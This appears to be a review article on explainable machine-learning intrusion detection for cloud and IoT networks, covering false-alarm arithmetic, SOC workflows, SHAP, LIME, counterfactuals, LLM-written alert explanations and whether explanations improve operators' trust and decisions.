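# Explainable intrusion detection for cloud and IoT networks: do explanations improve operators' trust and decisions?

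## Intrusion alerts in cloud and IoT networks and the people who act on them

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that watches a network or a computer and raises an alert when some activity looks like an attack. A person or another program then has to dismiss the alert, investigate it, or disconnect the machine involved. Researchers have worked on these systems since about 1980. Many recent ones use machine learning, so no person wrote the rule behind a given decision. Their designers therefore often add an explanation, usually a ranking of the traffic measurements that raised or lowered the model's score. Methods for producing such explanations are called explainable AI (XAI).

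Designers nearly always give trust as the reason for adding explanations. Siganos, Radoglou-Grammatikis and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection in the Internet of Things*, wrote that false alarms and a lack of explanations keep administrators from fully trusting machine-learning detectors. They studied the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning the cameras, thermostats, sensors and industrial controllers that people connect to networks. Wang, Azad and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI transparency in IoT intrusion detection using explainable AI techniques*, applied SHAP and LIME, two methods that give each input a share of the model's score, and concluded that users could now "understand and trust the reasoning behind AI decisions". They list as contributions a comparison of the two methods, an argument that explainability need not reduce accuracy, and a set of visualisations,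 but no test with users. For cloud networks, where customers rent computing from a provider, Banu and Sangeetha (2025), in *Intrumer*, make the same claim about trust and support it with detection scores on benchmark data.

An explanation may make operators trust the system more without improving their decisions. Better decisions require operators to act on correct alerts and dismiss false ones, but an operator who comes to trust every alert a little more will also accept more of the false ones.

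### From traffic to alert

An IDS can work from three kinds of record. A packet is the smallest unit of network traffic and contains addresses and content. A flow summarizes one exchange between two addresses, listing the protocol, the ports, the number of packets and bytes, and the time between packets. A log is a machine's record of its own activity. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical log line from a server, which records a failed password for a non-existent user called "admin", with the time, address and port.

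Siganos and colleagues describe a fairly standard pipeline for classifying network flows. A network switch copies all traffic to a spare port, and a capture program stores the packets. A second program condenses them into flow statistics. A cleaning step drops redundant measurements and rescales the rest. The trained model then classifies each flow as normal or as one of several named attacks, and SHAP computes what each measurement contributed. The system alerts the administrator by email, text message, push notification or dashboard entry.

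What can be explained about an alert depends heavily on how the system detects intrusions. In signature detection, people write patterns in advance that describe bad behaviour. This works quickly on known attacks but badly on new ones. Anomaly detection models normal behaviour and flags whatever departs from it. It can catch a new attack or an employee abusing a legitimate account, but an attacker who moves slowly can train the system to treat the attack as normal. A learned classifier is trained on labelled examples of both normal and hostile traffic. Like signature detection, it needs known attacks, but people cannot read its decision rule directly.

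When a signature triggers an alert, the pattern it matched can serve as the explanation, even if the pattern is a poor one. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners, one of whom had a customer that sold "drop tables". Every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers insert into web forms. Anyone who read the rule could see what had gone wrong, but some interviewees complained that commercial detection tools hid their rules from them.

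An alert is usually a short record. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, collected real alerts from a European company. One concerned an office computer that had tried to contact a server known for controlling infected machines. The alert was based on two log entries ten hours apart, and its main fields were the source and destination addresses, a count of hits, and what the firewall and the malware filter had done. Fields like these do not show whose computer it was or whether anybody had a good reason for the connection, so an analyst has to look that up.

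### What is different about clouds and connected devices

In a cloud, software starts and stops virtual machines as demand changes, so the address of a web server at noon may belong to a different machine an hour later. A detector that compares each machine with its own past behavior therefore has very little history to use. Many customers, or tenants, share the same hardware, and the provider prevents them from seeing each other's traffic. The provider can inspect the physical network and each tenant can inspect its own virtual machines, but neither can see everything. Some attacks also leave almost no trace in network traffic. For example, an intruder with a stolen access key can ask the provider's management interface to copy a disk or create a new administrator. The control-plane log records these requests, but a flow-based detector doesn't process that log.

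Practitioners report trouble on most of these points. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), which a security vendor sponsored, 58% of respondents named limited cloud expertise as an obstacle to detecting threats in the cloud, 53% named the complexity of using several clouds at once, and half named poor visibility. Research systems can be tested under quite different conditions. Banu and Sangeetha tested their cloud detector on three data sets. One of them, NSL-KDD, is a cleaned-up version of simulated traffic from the late 1990s, before commercial clouds existed.

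IoT networks have nearly the opposite problem, since the devices stay in place for years but are poorly protected. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation* (Tolay, 2026), a design proposal without measurements, lists the usual weaknesses: default passwords, little memory or processing power, hardly any logging, and vendors who stop issuing updates while the device is still in use. Such hardware often cannot run security software, so detection moves to the gateway, the router that connects the devices to the internet. A program there can compute flow statistics without reading the contents of packets. One gateway may serve products from a dozen makers, each with its own protocols and normal traffic patterns. Detection and explanation must also share the gateway's limited processing time.

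Tolay also suggests what a useful explanation would be in this setting. The administrator should read that a camera sent an unusual number of connection requests to many destinations, not that some normalised feature had a high weight. To provide this explanation, the system must know that the address belongs to a camera.

### Who decides, and what they can do

In a large organisation the alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors its systems. Rastogi and colleagues describe the usual three tiers of analysts. Tier 1 analysts do triage, which means checking whether an alert is valid, judging how severe it is, and closing it or passing it on. Tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts passed on to them and connect them with other events. Tier 3 analysts search for intruders who triggered no alert, do forensic work and refine the detection rules. By number, most of the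 decisions that an explanation might help with fall to tier 1 analysts, who tend to have the least experience and time.

Tier 1 analysts often follow playbooks, written procedures for each kind of alert. Kersten (2023) points out that playbooks go out of date or cover only generic cases, and that some commercial SOCs use them so rigidly that the analyst does little more than execute an algorithm. Where a playbook already determines the response, an explanation can hardly change the analyst's decision.

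SANS (2025), a training institute that surveys the field every year, describes a baseline SOC as ten full-time people providing cover day and night. If each works forty hours a week, about two can be on shift at any time. SOCs also differ in their authority to act on alerts. Many companies hire an outside SOC, and one lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that such a team may only monitor and notify. It cannot shut down a connection, so the customer decides what to do based on what the analyst passes along.

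Connected devices often have no SOC monitoring them. In a SANS (2026) survey of 444 practitioners, only 45% of SOCs monitored industrial and IoT devices even partly. In a school, a clinic or a small factory, the operator may be a network administrator with many other duties. At home, the operator is whoever set up the router, and that person gets a message on a phone, with no log to consult and no colleague to ask. These groups differ so much that applying a finding about one to another needs justification, and nearly all the field evidence concerns SOC analysts.

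An operator can respond to an alert by recording the event and doing nothing more, watching the device more closely, asking a colleague or customer, limiting the device's traffic, blocking a connection for a while, or quarantining the machine. Sometimes the best option is to change the detection rule so that the same alert does not come back. How much harm a mistake does depends on the action and the device. Blocking a thermostat for ten minutes is a nuisance, while blocking a bedside monitor could harm a patient. Programs already take some of these steps. Among the organisations that Lemon surveyed, 66% had partly automated their response and 13% had fully automated it, down from 16% a year before, a decline that Lemon attributes to caution about false alarms.

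### Why most alerts are false

That caution has an arithmetical basis. Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows in a day and 100 of them are malicious. The IDS detects 99% of the malicious flows and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 true alerts. There are 999,900 harmless flows, and 0.1% of those comes to about 1,000 false alerts. So about 9% of the alerts are real. In the notation of Bayes' theorem:

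P(attack | alert) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

People tend to expect a much higher figure because they read "0.1% false alarms" as the share of alerts that are false, when it is the share of harmless flows that trigger an alert. Neglecting how rare attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy. Better detection barely helps, because even if a system caught all 100 attacks, only 9% of its alerts would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% raises that share to about half.

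In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for a small installation with a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of the alarms would be real. At one per 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. The same reasoning applies to current detectors. The best model of Siganos and colleagues scored 99.92% accuracy on IoT traffic with a false-positive rate of 0.04%, on a balanced data set, one in which every class of traffic has about the same number of examples. If those rates carried over unchanged to a network where one flow in 10,000 is hostile, about one alert in five would be real. (This is a rough transfer, since their figure averages over several classes.)

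The low share of real attacks among alerts also affects how operators should be judged. In the 9% example, an operator who dismisses every alert unread is right 91% of the time but misses all 99 attacks, while one who accepts every alert catches them all but also pursues about a thousand false alarms. If an explanation made operators more willing to accept alerts in general, without helping them tell real attacks from false alarms, they would accept about ten more false alarms for each additional attack they caught.

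### Volume and fatigue

Real networks can be far worse than the example. Yang, Iyer, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained four years of network alerts from the SOC of a supercomputing centre in Illinois, a total of 115 million, or nearly 80,000 a day. The centre recorded 11 successful attacks in the overlapping period. This suggests that very few alerts lead to a break-in, but the ratio is not a false-alarm rate, since many alerts will have concerned real attempts that failed. In a presentation of the study, Yang (2024) said that analysing a successful attack after it was found took 53.2 days on average.

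Figures for ordinary companies vary so widely that they are hard to use. According to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), a survey by the Ponemon Institute found an average of 4,330 alerts a day, with seven staff to handle them and 37% investigated. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and a mean near 1,000. Vendors of security products paid for both surveys. Part of the difference arises because a few very large networks pull the mean above the median. Part must also come from definitions, because the two surveys cannot mean the same thing by investigating an alert. Seven people who investigate 37% of 4,330 alerts in an eight-hour day have about two minutes for each, while Prophet Security's respondents reported an average of 75 minutes for a thorough investigation.

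Analysts are short of time under either definition. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), another sponsored paper, calculates that 4,500 alerts, at ten minutes each, would occupy nearly 94 analysts for a full day without a break. Any explanation therefore has to be useful enough to justify the time analysts spend reading it.

Under this load, people become slower, more sceptical and more inclined to close an alert unread, a problem known as alert fatigue. Axelsson predicted this before anyone had run experiments on intrusion alarms, drawing on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. The usual cautionary example is the 2013 theft of credit card data from the American retailer Target. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a newly bought detection tool caught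 the malware and the SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. Staff had also switched off the tool's ability to delete the malware automatically. The idea that a history of false alarms caused the inaction is plausible, but it is only a guess.

Studies disagree on how serious a problem false alarms are. In 73% of the answers to Lemon they are a leading challenge, but a 2019 interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not regard them as a significant problem. A study by Alahmadi and colleagues may reconcile these findings. One analyst in that study put the share of false positives at 99%, but closer questioning showed that many of these were what another analyst called benign triggers. In such cases, the rule correctly matched something, such as an outdated version of Java, but the alert was of no use because the organisation had a legitimate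 reason to accept the issue.

### An anomaly is not yet an attack

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson described a more general form of this problem in 2010, in *Outside the Closed World*. They attributed much of the gap between the many learned anomaly detectors researchers had published and the few that operators ran to what they called the semantic gap. A detector that has learned normal traffic is working as designed when it flags something rare, but the operator needs to know what the rare thing means for this particular network. That depends on local policy, which is often vague and seldom written down in a form a program could use. If one site forbids file sharing and another tolerates it at low volume, the same flow is an incident at the first and ordinary traffic at the second, and statistical refinement cannot determine which. Sommer and Paxson asked researchers to work out what their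 detectors' output meant from the operator's point of view. This is the original case for explanations in the field, and it concerned usefulness more than trust.

Analysts also have trouble with the gap. Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 analysts half an hour to judge six past alerts from their own SOC using their normal tools and to write down the reason for each verdict.

| What set off the alert | Logged events | Right verdict (of 12) | Right reason (of 12) |
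|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by the company's own security scanner | 2,034 | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic, which a firewall rule allowed | 1,340 | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with a server that controls infected machines | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | 31,518 | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated transmissions on an unstable WiFi link | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Infected script that the endpoint protection quarantined | 2 | 10 | 4 |

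The analysts got 83% of the verdicts right but could give the actual cause for fewer than four in ten of those correct verdicts. Some said that a case had felt normal. Many complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or in the asset database, the company's register of its own machines. The study is small, its alerts came from written rules rather than a learned model, and five minutes is a short time to write a justification that satisfies three strict coders. Even so, the results complicate the idea that operators need reasons to decide correctly, at least for these six alerts, four of which were harmless.

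When analysts did find the reason, it tended to come from outside the traffic. Those who correctly explained the scheduled scan had looked up the source address in the asset database and found that it belonged to the company's own scanner. A ranking of flow measurements for that alert would probably put the number of ports contacted at the top. This would accurately explain why a model flagged the traffic, but it would not show whether the scanner belonged to the company or an intruder.

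## How an intrusion alert is explained

Suppose a security camera in a small office normally sends video to one server and gets the time from another. One night it starts sending 900 connection requests a minute, many of them to addresses it has never contacted. A classifier on the office gateway scores traffic from 0 to 1 and raises an alert at 0.60 or above. It scores the camera's traffic 0.90. Without an explanation, the administrator receives the camera's address, the time, the score and perhaps the label "reconnaissance", meaning that somebody is looking for machines to attack.

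To keep the arithmetic short, assume the classifier uses only two measurements, the request rate and the number of new destinations. Real classifiers use many more. CICIoT2023, a collection of recorded attacks on IoT devices that researchers often use for testing, has more than 40 measurements for each flow.

### Dividing the score among the measurements

Without either measurement, the classifier gives 0.10, the average score on this network. It gives 0.50 with the request rate alone, 0.30 with the new destinations alone, and 0.90 with both, so together the two measurements raise the score by 0.80. If the measurements are revealed one at a time and each is credited with the increase that follows, their shares of this rise depend on the order.

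| Order | Share of request rate | Share of new destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate first | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 |
| New destinations first | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The averages are the Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee applied them to the output of classifiers under the name SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). For M measurements the formula is:

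φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here N is the set of all measurements, S is a group of them (a coalition) that leaves out measurement i, and f(S) is the expected score when the classifier knows only the members of S. The second bracket is the rise from adding i. The first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two measurements it is always ½:

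φ(request rate) = ½ (0.50 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50

φ(new destinations) = ½ (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.30

The administrator would usually see this as a waterfall plot, a bar chart that starts at 0.10, rises by 0.50 for the request rate and 0.30 for the new destinations, and ends at 0.90.

The case for Shapley values over other divisions is partly mathematical. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, list three properties that only this division has together. The shares add up to the score, a missing measurement gets nothing, and a measurement never loses credit when someone changes the model to rely on it more. They also asked 34 people recruited online to divide a 60-point rise in disease risk between a fever and a cough. The most common answer was the equal split that the Shapley formula gives. This suggests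 that people find the division natural, but not that it helps them judge an alert.

The two bars do not show how much of the score depends on the measurements occurring together. Separately, the measurements raise the score by 0.40 and 0.20, and the remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present. SHAP splits that joint part equally between them. Lundberg and colleagues therefore also define interaction values, which would show the administrator 0.40, 0.20 and a joint 0.20. For the camera, the joint part may be the most informative. A high request rate alone could come from faulty firmware that keeps retrying one server, and new destinations alone could mean that the manufacturer has moved its servers, but the two together look much more like scanning.

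A classifier needs a number for every input, so SHAP programs must fill in any measurement it is supposed not to "know". They usually use values from other recorded traffic, called background data, and average the resulting scores. Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues (2026), in *HiFi-XAI*, object that traffic measurements are strongly correlated, so this procedure creates flows that could not exist, such as 900 requests in a minute with a total of three packets. The classifier's scores for such flows may be arbitrary. An alternative is to draw only values that fit the known measurements, but then a measurement that the classifier ignores can receive a share because it is correlated with one that the classifier uses. The usual SHAP program for tree models offers a version of each approach. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the two versions give different shares whenever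 measurements are correlated, so an alert can have two different SHAP explanations that are both computed correctly.

In every version, the shares describe the classifier, not the cause of the traffic. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which puts waterfall plots into forensic reports, warns that the plots cannot prove malicious intent. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) likewise says that attributions do not by themselves establish causal relevance or analyst trust.

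Even researchers can misread these plots. In *Explainable Threat Attribution for IoT Networks Using Conditional SHAP*, Ozechi and Okonkwoabutu (2026) trained a classifier to sort IoT traffic into eight classes and drew one waterfall plot per class. They read a fall in the brute-force score from −2.38 to −7.65 as confident detection of password guessing, but a fall in the denial-of-service score from 1.24 to −2.78 as confident rejection of that class. A lower score counts against a class, so only the second reading makes sense. The only score that rose was for distributed denial of service, in which many machines flood a target. They built the plots from average measurements, and over 70% of the data was this kind of traffic, so all eight plots may well describe the same average flow.

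### Why some models are quick to explain

The formula covers every possible coalition, and each added measurement doubles the number of coalitions. With 46 measurements, there are about 70 trillion. The method a program uses to avoid evaluating them all depends on the information it has about the classifier.

A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether the request rate is above 300 a minute, until it reaches a leaf that holds a score. Many intrusion detectors add up the scores of hundreds of trees. If a measurement is unknown, a program can follow both branches and weight them by the share of training examples that went each way. TreeSHAP does this for all coalitions in one pass by recording, at each branch, the proportion of coalitions of each size that would reach it. For M measurements and T trees with up to L leaves and a depth of D, this reduces the running time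 from the order of TL2^M to the order of TLD², so it no longer grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees over 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds.

KernelSHAP works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's scores. It samples some coalitions, fills in the unknown measurements, collects the scores and fits a linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) sets out the fit, including the constraint that the shares must sum to the total rise. According to *RelShap* (2026), very small and very large coalitions get the most weight, and the program enumerates every coalition when there are few enough. KernelSHAP is slow because it can't use the classifier's internal structure and must run the classifier many times. With 2,000 sampled coalitions, each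 filled in from 100 background flows, explaining one alert takes 200,000 runs. Sampling also adds noise to the estimates, while TreeSHAP's are exact, as Lundberg, Erion and colleagues note in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019).

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It replaces the classifier, in the neighbourhood of one case, with a model simple enough to read. For the camera, the program makes a few thousand altered copies of the traffic record, some with fewer requests and some with fewer new destinations. It runs the classifier on each copy and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Then it fits a linear model g to the classifier's scores f by minimising

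Σ π(z) [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

over the copies z, where π(z) is the weight, usually with a limit on how many measurements g may use. The coefficients of g are the explanation. The administrator might read "more than 300 requests a minute: +0.45" and "more than 20 new destinations: +0.25".

These numbers need not add up to 0.80, and they depend on how large a neighbourhood the designer chooses. If the camera is far above both thresholds, small changes leave the score at 0.90, so a narrow neighbourhood gives coefficients close to zero. A wide neighbourhood gives large coefficients but averages over traffic quite unlike the camera's. Two runs can also differ because the copies are random.

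LIME can also be hard to use when preprocessing has rescaled the inputs it displays. *Explainable AI-Driven Threat Detection and Response for Industrial IoT* (Khandan, Beyazgul and colleagues, 2025) shows a LIME display for a denial-of-service alert in which the source-byte ratio is 1.00, the average user time is 0.69 and the service is 0.89. "Service" was presumably the name of a protocol before rescaling, and an operator could not look up 0.89 in any log. As Tolay argued, somebody has to translate the display back into statements about the device.

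An explanation can describe a model that sorts alerts instead of the detector that raised them. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) uses LIME, SHAP and two methods specific to neural networks to explain how such a network sorts existing alerts into important and irrelevant ones. An operator who reads one of these explanations learns why the alert was classified as important, which may have little to do with why the detector raised it.

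### What would have cleared the alert

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the traffic that would have changed the verdict. In the example, the camera would score 0.30 with a normal request rate and 0.50 with only familiar destinations, so either change would bring it below the threshold of 0.60. If the threshold were 0.40, only the normal request rate would prevent the alert, although the SHAP values would stay the same. The administrator might read, "There would have been no alert if the camera had contacted only its usual addresses." This suggests finding out who owns the new addresses.

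Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, generate counterfactuals with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. They add noise to the flagged flow's record and then remove it step by step. At each step they push the record towards a harmless verdict while penalising its distance from the original. One flow yields several counterfactuals. They then fit a decision tree that separates groups of attacks from harmless traffic, and take from it value ranges that could serve as filtering rules.

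A counterfactual counts as valid here if the classifier labels it harmless, but it may still describe traffic that no device could send. Flow measurements constrain one another: the mean packet size must lie between the smallest and the largest, and the total number of bytes must match the number and sizes of the packets. An algorithm that changes one measurement without adjusting the others can break these constraints. Galwaduge and Samarabandu also ask for plausibility, meaning that a counterfactual should resemble the training data, but a record can resemble that data even if no sequence of packets could produce it.

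Counterfactuals also serve a different purpose in security. Much of the earlier research concerned people who were refused a loan and wanted to know what would get them accepted. An administrator doesn't want an infected camera to be classified as harmless, but an attacker does, and could read "fewer than 300 requests a minute" as instructions for avoiding detection.

With a what-if tool, the operator chooses the changes. The administrator could enter 200 requests a minute, leave the destinations unchanged and see the new score. A partial dependence plot applies such changes to every recorded flow. The program sets the request rate to 100 for all of them, averages the scores, repeats this for 200, 300 and so on, and draws a curve through the averages. The curve describes the classifier in general, so it might show that scores climb steeply above 300 but would not explain this particular alert.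 The average can also mislead if 300 requests a minute is ordinary for a video recorder but alarming for a thermostat. A related plot shows such differences by drawing a separate curve for each flow. All these tools can produce impossible combinations of measurements, for the same reason that SHAP can.

### Readable models and methods built for security

A classifier that people can read doesn't need an approximate explanation. For example, a small decision tree might contain the rule "if requests per minute exceed 300 and new destinations exceed 20, then attack". This rule is what the classifier actually computes, so an operator who disagrees with it can change it.

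The evidence is mixed on whether readable models detect fewer attacks. *Think Fast* (Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2025) compared six classifiers on CICIDS2017, a standard set of recorded attacks. A single decision tree reached 99.85% accuracy, while the three neural networks reached between 93.9% and 95.8%, so readability did not reduce accuracy on that benchmark. Size is a bigger difficulty, because nobody can follow the path through 1,000 trees. The most popular tree-based detectors therefore need SHAP, like any other opaque model.

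A simple model can also mislead, even when its coefficients are easy to read. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues simulated patients whose risk depended only on age and body mass. When the relationship was curved enough, a linear model compensated by giving weight to irrelevant measurements.

Some neural networks produce attention weights as part of their normal operation. These are numbers, usually summing to 1, that set how much each input or moment contributes to the next step of the calculation. For the camera, the minute when the requests began might receive 70% of the weight, which could help an analyst find the right place in the log. However, the weight does not show whether that minute raised or lowered the score, and later steps may cancel that minute's effect.

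Two methods were designed for security problems. LEMNA (Guo and colleagues, 2018) modifies LIME by fitting a mixture of several linear models, because the boundary between harmless and hostile inputs often bends sharply. It also favours giving similar importance scores to neighbouring inputs, such as consecutive bytes of a program. xNIDS (Wei and colleagues, 2023) explains detectors whose output depends on earlier traffic as well as the current packet. According to *eX-NIDS* (Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025), xNIDS uses the importance scores to write defensive rules. The administrator might then see a proposed firewall rule limiting the camera's connection requests, along with the measurements that led to it.

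### Explanations written by language models

Language models write most of the newer explanations in plain English, and they do so in two very different ways.

In the first, another program computes the attributions and the language model only puts them into words. *Interpretable Anomaly-Based DDoS Detection in AI-RAN with XAI and LLMs* (2025), which concerns mobile networks, describes a prompt for this. The prompt contains tables of SHAP and LIME values for the alert, a table of each measurement's average importance, a couple of example explanations written by people, and an instruction to summarise the tables and suggest countermeasures. HuntGPT, one of the systems in the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), also lets operators ask follow-up questions.

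For the camera, the narration might read, "The alert is mainly due to an unusually high number of connection requests, and also to contact with many new addresses. This is typical of a device that has joined a botnet." An operator can check the first sentence against the SHAP values but not the second, because the tables contain nothing about botnets. A narrator can also drop a minus sign, confuse units or overstate a small share. If the attributions are poor, the narrator will still turn them into convincing prose, a problem that Awasthi and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out".

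The second way is to give the language model the traffic record and the verdict and have it write its own rationale. Houssel and colleagues built and tested such a system, telling GPT-4 and Llama 3 that a detector had flagged a flow as malicious and asking why. Neither model received the detector's internal values or any attributions, so the explanation was a theory about the traffic. It could be correct about the attack even if it had nothing to do with how the detector reached its verdict.

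Two experts checked the explanations for 50 flows and counted one as correct only if every argument in it was correct. By that standard, 40% of GPT-4's explanations and 26% of Llama 3's were correct. Houssel and colleagues then added definitions of the measurements, the location and reputation of the addresses, and a history of earlier connections. GPT-4's score rose to 80%, but Llama 3's rose only to 36%. Both models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably do better. However, all 50 flows were malicious and the prompt identified them as such, so the test doesn't show how the system would explain a false alarm, the usual case in most networks. A language model may well produce reasons if it is asked why harmless traffic is malicious.

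One of the published examples shows how hard these rationales are to check. GPT-4, given the additional context, described a flow of less than four kilobytes to and from a web server as a connection of over 71 minutes that might be maintaining unauthorised access. The duration field does contain 4,294,920 milliseconds, but the same record gives 47 milliseconds for each direction, and the recorded throughput also fits 47 milliseconds. A 32-bit counter of microseconds overflows at about 4,294,967 milliseconds, exactly 47 more than the value in the duration field, so the 71 minutes are almost certainly a recording error. The evaluation did not catch this kind of error either, because its scoring guide gives 71 minutes as the correct reading of a nearly identical value.

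A designer could instead have the language model detect intrusions and show its written reasoning. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) classifies such step-by-step reasoning as intrinsic interpretability, though the text may still leave out what determined the answer. In *Towards Explainable Network Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models*, Houssel and Layeghy (2024) found GPT-4 and Llama 3 unfit to detect malicious flows. That finding is dated, but cost is still a reason to run a small classifier on every flow and use a language model only for alerts.

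### Where systems compute the explanation

In an IoT network, the choice of where to compute an explanation is mostly between the gateway and a remote server. HiFi-XAI uses a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer comparable to a small gateway. A server first trains the detector, which can be of almost any type, and builds an index of the training traffic. When an alert comes, the Pi looks up the flows most similar to the flagged one, fits a small statistical model to them and uses it to fill in unknown measurements for the Shapley calculation. Each explanation took 71 to 125 seconds, so the administrator would get the reasons a minute or two after the alert.

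Awasthi and colleagues designed this procedure to avoid impossible flows, but it may only partly succeed. As printed, the algorithm draws a complete record from the model of similar traffic, then puts the flow's known measurements back in. The filled-in values are therefore typical of similar traffic but can still clash with this flow's known measurements. A small language model, Gemma 2B, then turns the most important measurements into a narrative for security operators. One sample describes a denial-of-service attack "or" a reconnaissance scan that uses one of two kinds of flood, so the operator still has to find out which it was.

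In the system by Jamshidi and colleagues, the gateway detects the attack and sends a message of at most 1.2 kilobytes to a large language model elsewhere. The model returns a refined attack name, a confidence value, a severity level and a recommended countermeasure, which go to analysts and to automated defences. The system discards answers with a confidence below 0.60. The message contains the gateway's processor load, memory use, delay and energy consumption, the anomaly score, and a stock description of the attack that the classifier named. In the camera example, the language model would not receive the 900 requests or the new addresses, so anything it wrote about them would come from the stock description. If the classifier had named the wrong attack, the explanation would be based on that mistake.

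*Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (Haider, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for hospitals that also relies on the gateway, which runs a small model of each medical device's normal behaviour. The model's prediction errors feed into a classifier with temporal attention, and the designers then apply SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals to provide evidence for each decision. They note briefly that their data sets contain flow statistics without addresses or ports, a limitation that matters a great deal for explanations. Khandan and colleagues also dropped those columns before training. This is sensible, since a classifier could otherwise memorise the addresses of the attacking machines in the test laboratory. But a classifier trained this way has no measurement for "new destinations", the most useful fact about the camera, so no attribution method could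 identify it and it would have to come from another source.

Banu and Sangeetha's Intrumer, a detection system for clouds, distributes its modules across the provider's infrastructure. One module captures traffic, selects measurements and makes a first classification with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method. A transformer, a neural network that relies on attention, then classifies the traffic as normal or malicious. A third module interprets the result and sends alarms to neighbouring detectors, servers and the affected devices. Banu and Sangeetha count the measurement selection and naive Bayes among the explainable parts, but both steps come before the transformer's classification and can't explain it. It is also odd that a system meant to build trust and help administrators and analysts sends its alarms mostly to machines, which need instructions rather than explanations.

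### What federated training changes

In federated training, gateways at many sites jointly train a classifier. Each gateway trains its own copy on local traffic and sends only the updated parameters to a server, which combines them and sends back the result. Hospitals and companies can thus learn from attacks on other sites while keeping their own traffic data on site.

SHAP is harder to define in a federated system, because it needs background traffic and the server has none. In *XAI-SOH-FL*, Aslam, Hassan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network across nine simulated gateways, each holding only six of the nine kinds of traffic. After combining the updates, they ran KernelSHAP with 100 background flows from the test data. The operator of a real federated system would not have a central test set, and would have to use each site's own traffic or agree on a shared sample.

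The choice of sample affects the explanation the administrator sees, even when the classifier and the camera's traffic stay the same. Suppose the shared sample gives the baseline of 0.10 used above, but the average score at the camera's office is 0.30 because devices there often contact new video servers. The explanation divides a rise of 0.80 among the features if it uses the shared sample, but only 0.60 if it uses local traffic. The new destinations would probably get a smaller share with local traffic, since they are less unusual there. Aslam and colleagues acknowledge that feature importances from the combined model may not fit individual sites. The classifier also changes with every round of training, so an analyst who reopens an old alert needs to know which version produced its explanation.

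Acting on a shared ranking is even riskier. Aslam and colleagues suggest that if a long flow duration was a main reason for an alert, engineers could add a rule that flags flows above some duration. In the office example, the camera's ordinary video stream is one very long flow, so such a rule could flag it every day.

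## Trust and correct reliance: theory and measurement

Psychologists studied how people work with fallible machines, mostly in cockpits and control rooms, long before intrusion alerts came with explanations. They distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. The usual definition of trust comes from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which describes it as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. An operator relies on an IDS by acting on its verdict, whether or not they trust it.

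Trust and reliance can differ. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much. For example, a tier 1 analyst whose playbook requires escalating every malware alert must act on the alerts even if they have little trust in the system that produces them.

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is over-reliance, such as quarantining a harmless camera because the IDS flagged it. Disuse is under-reliance, such as closing an alert about a real break-in. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, note that false alarms often cause disuse, which fits Axelsson's prediction about intrusion alarms. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give a lethal example. By their account, the combat system of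 the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected that output and shot the aircraft down.

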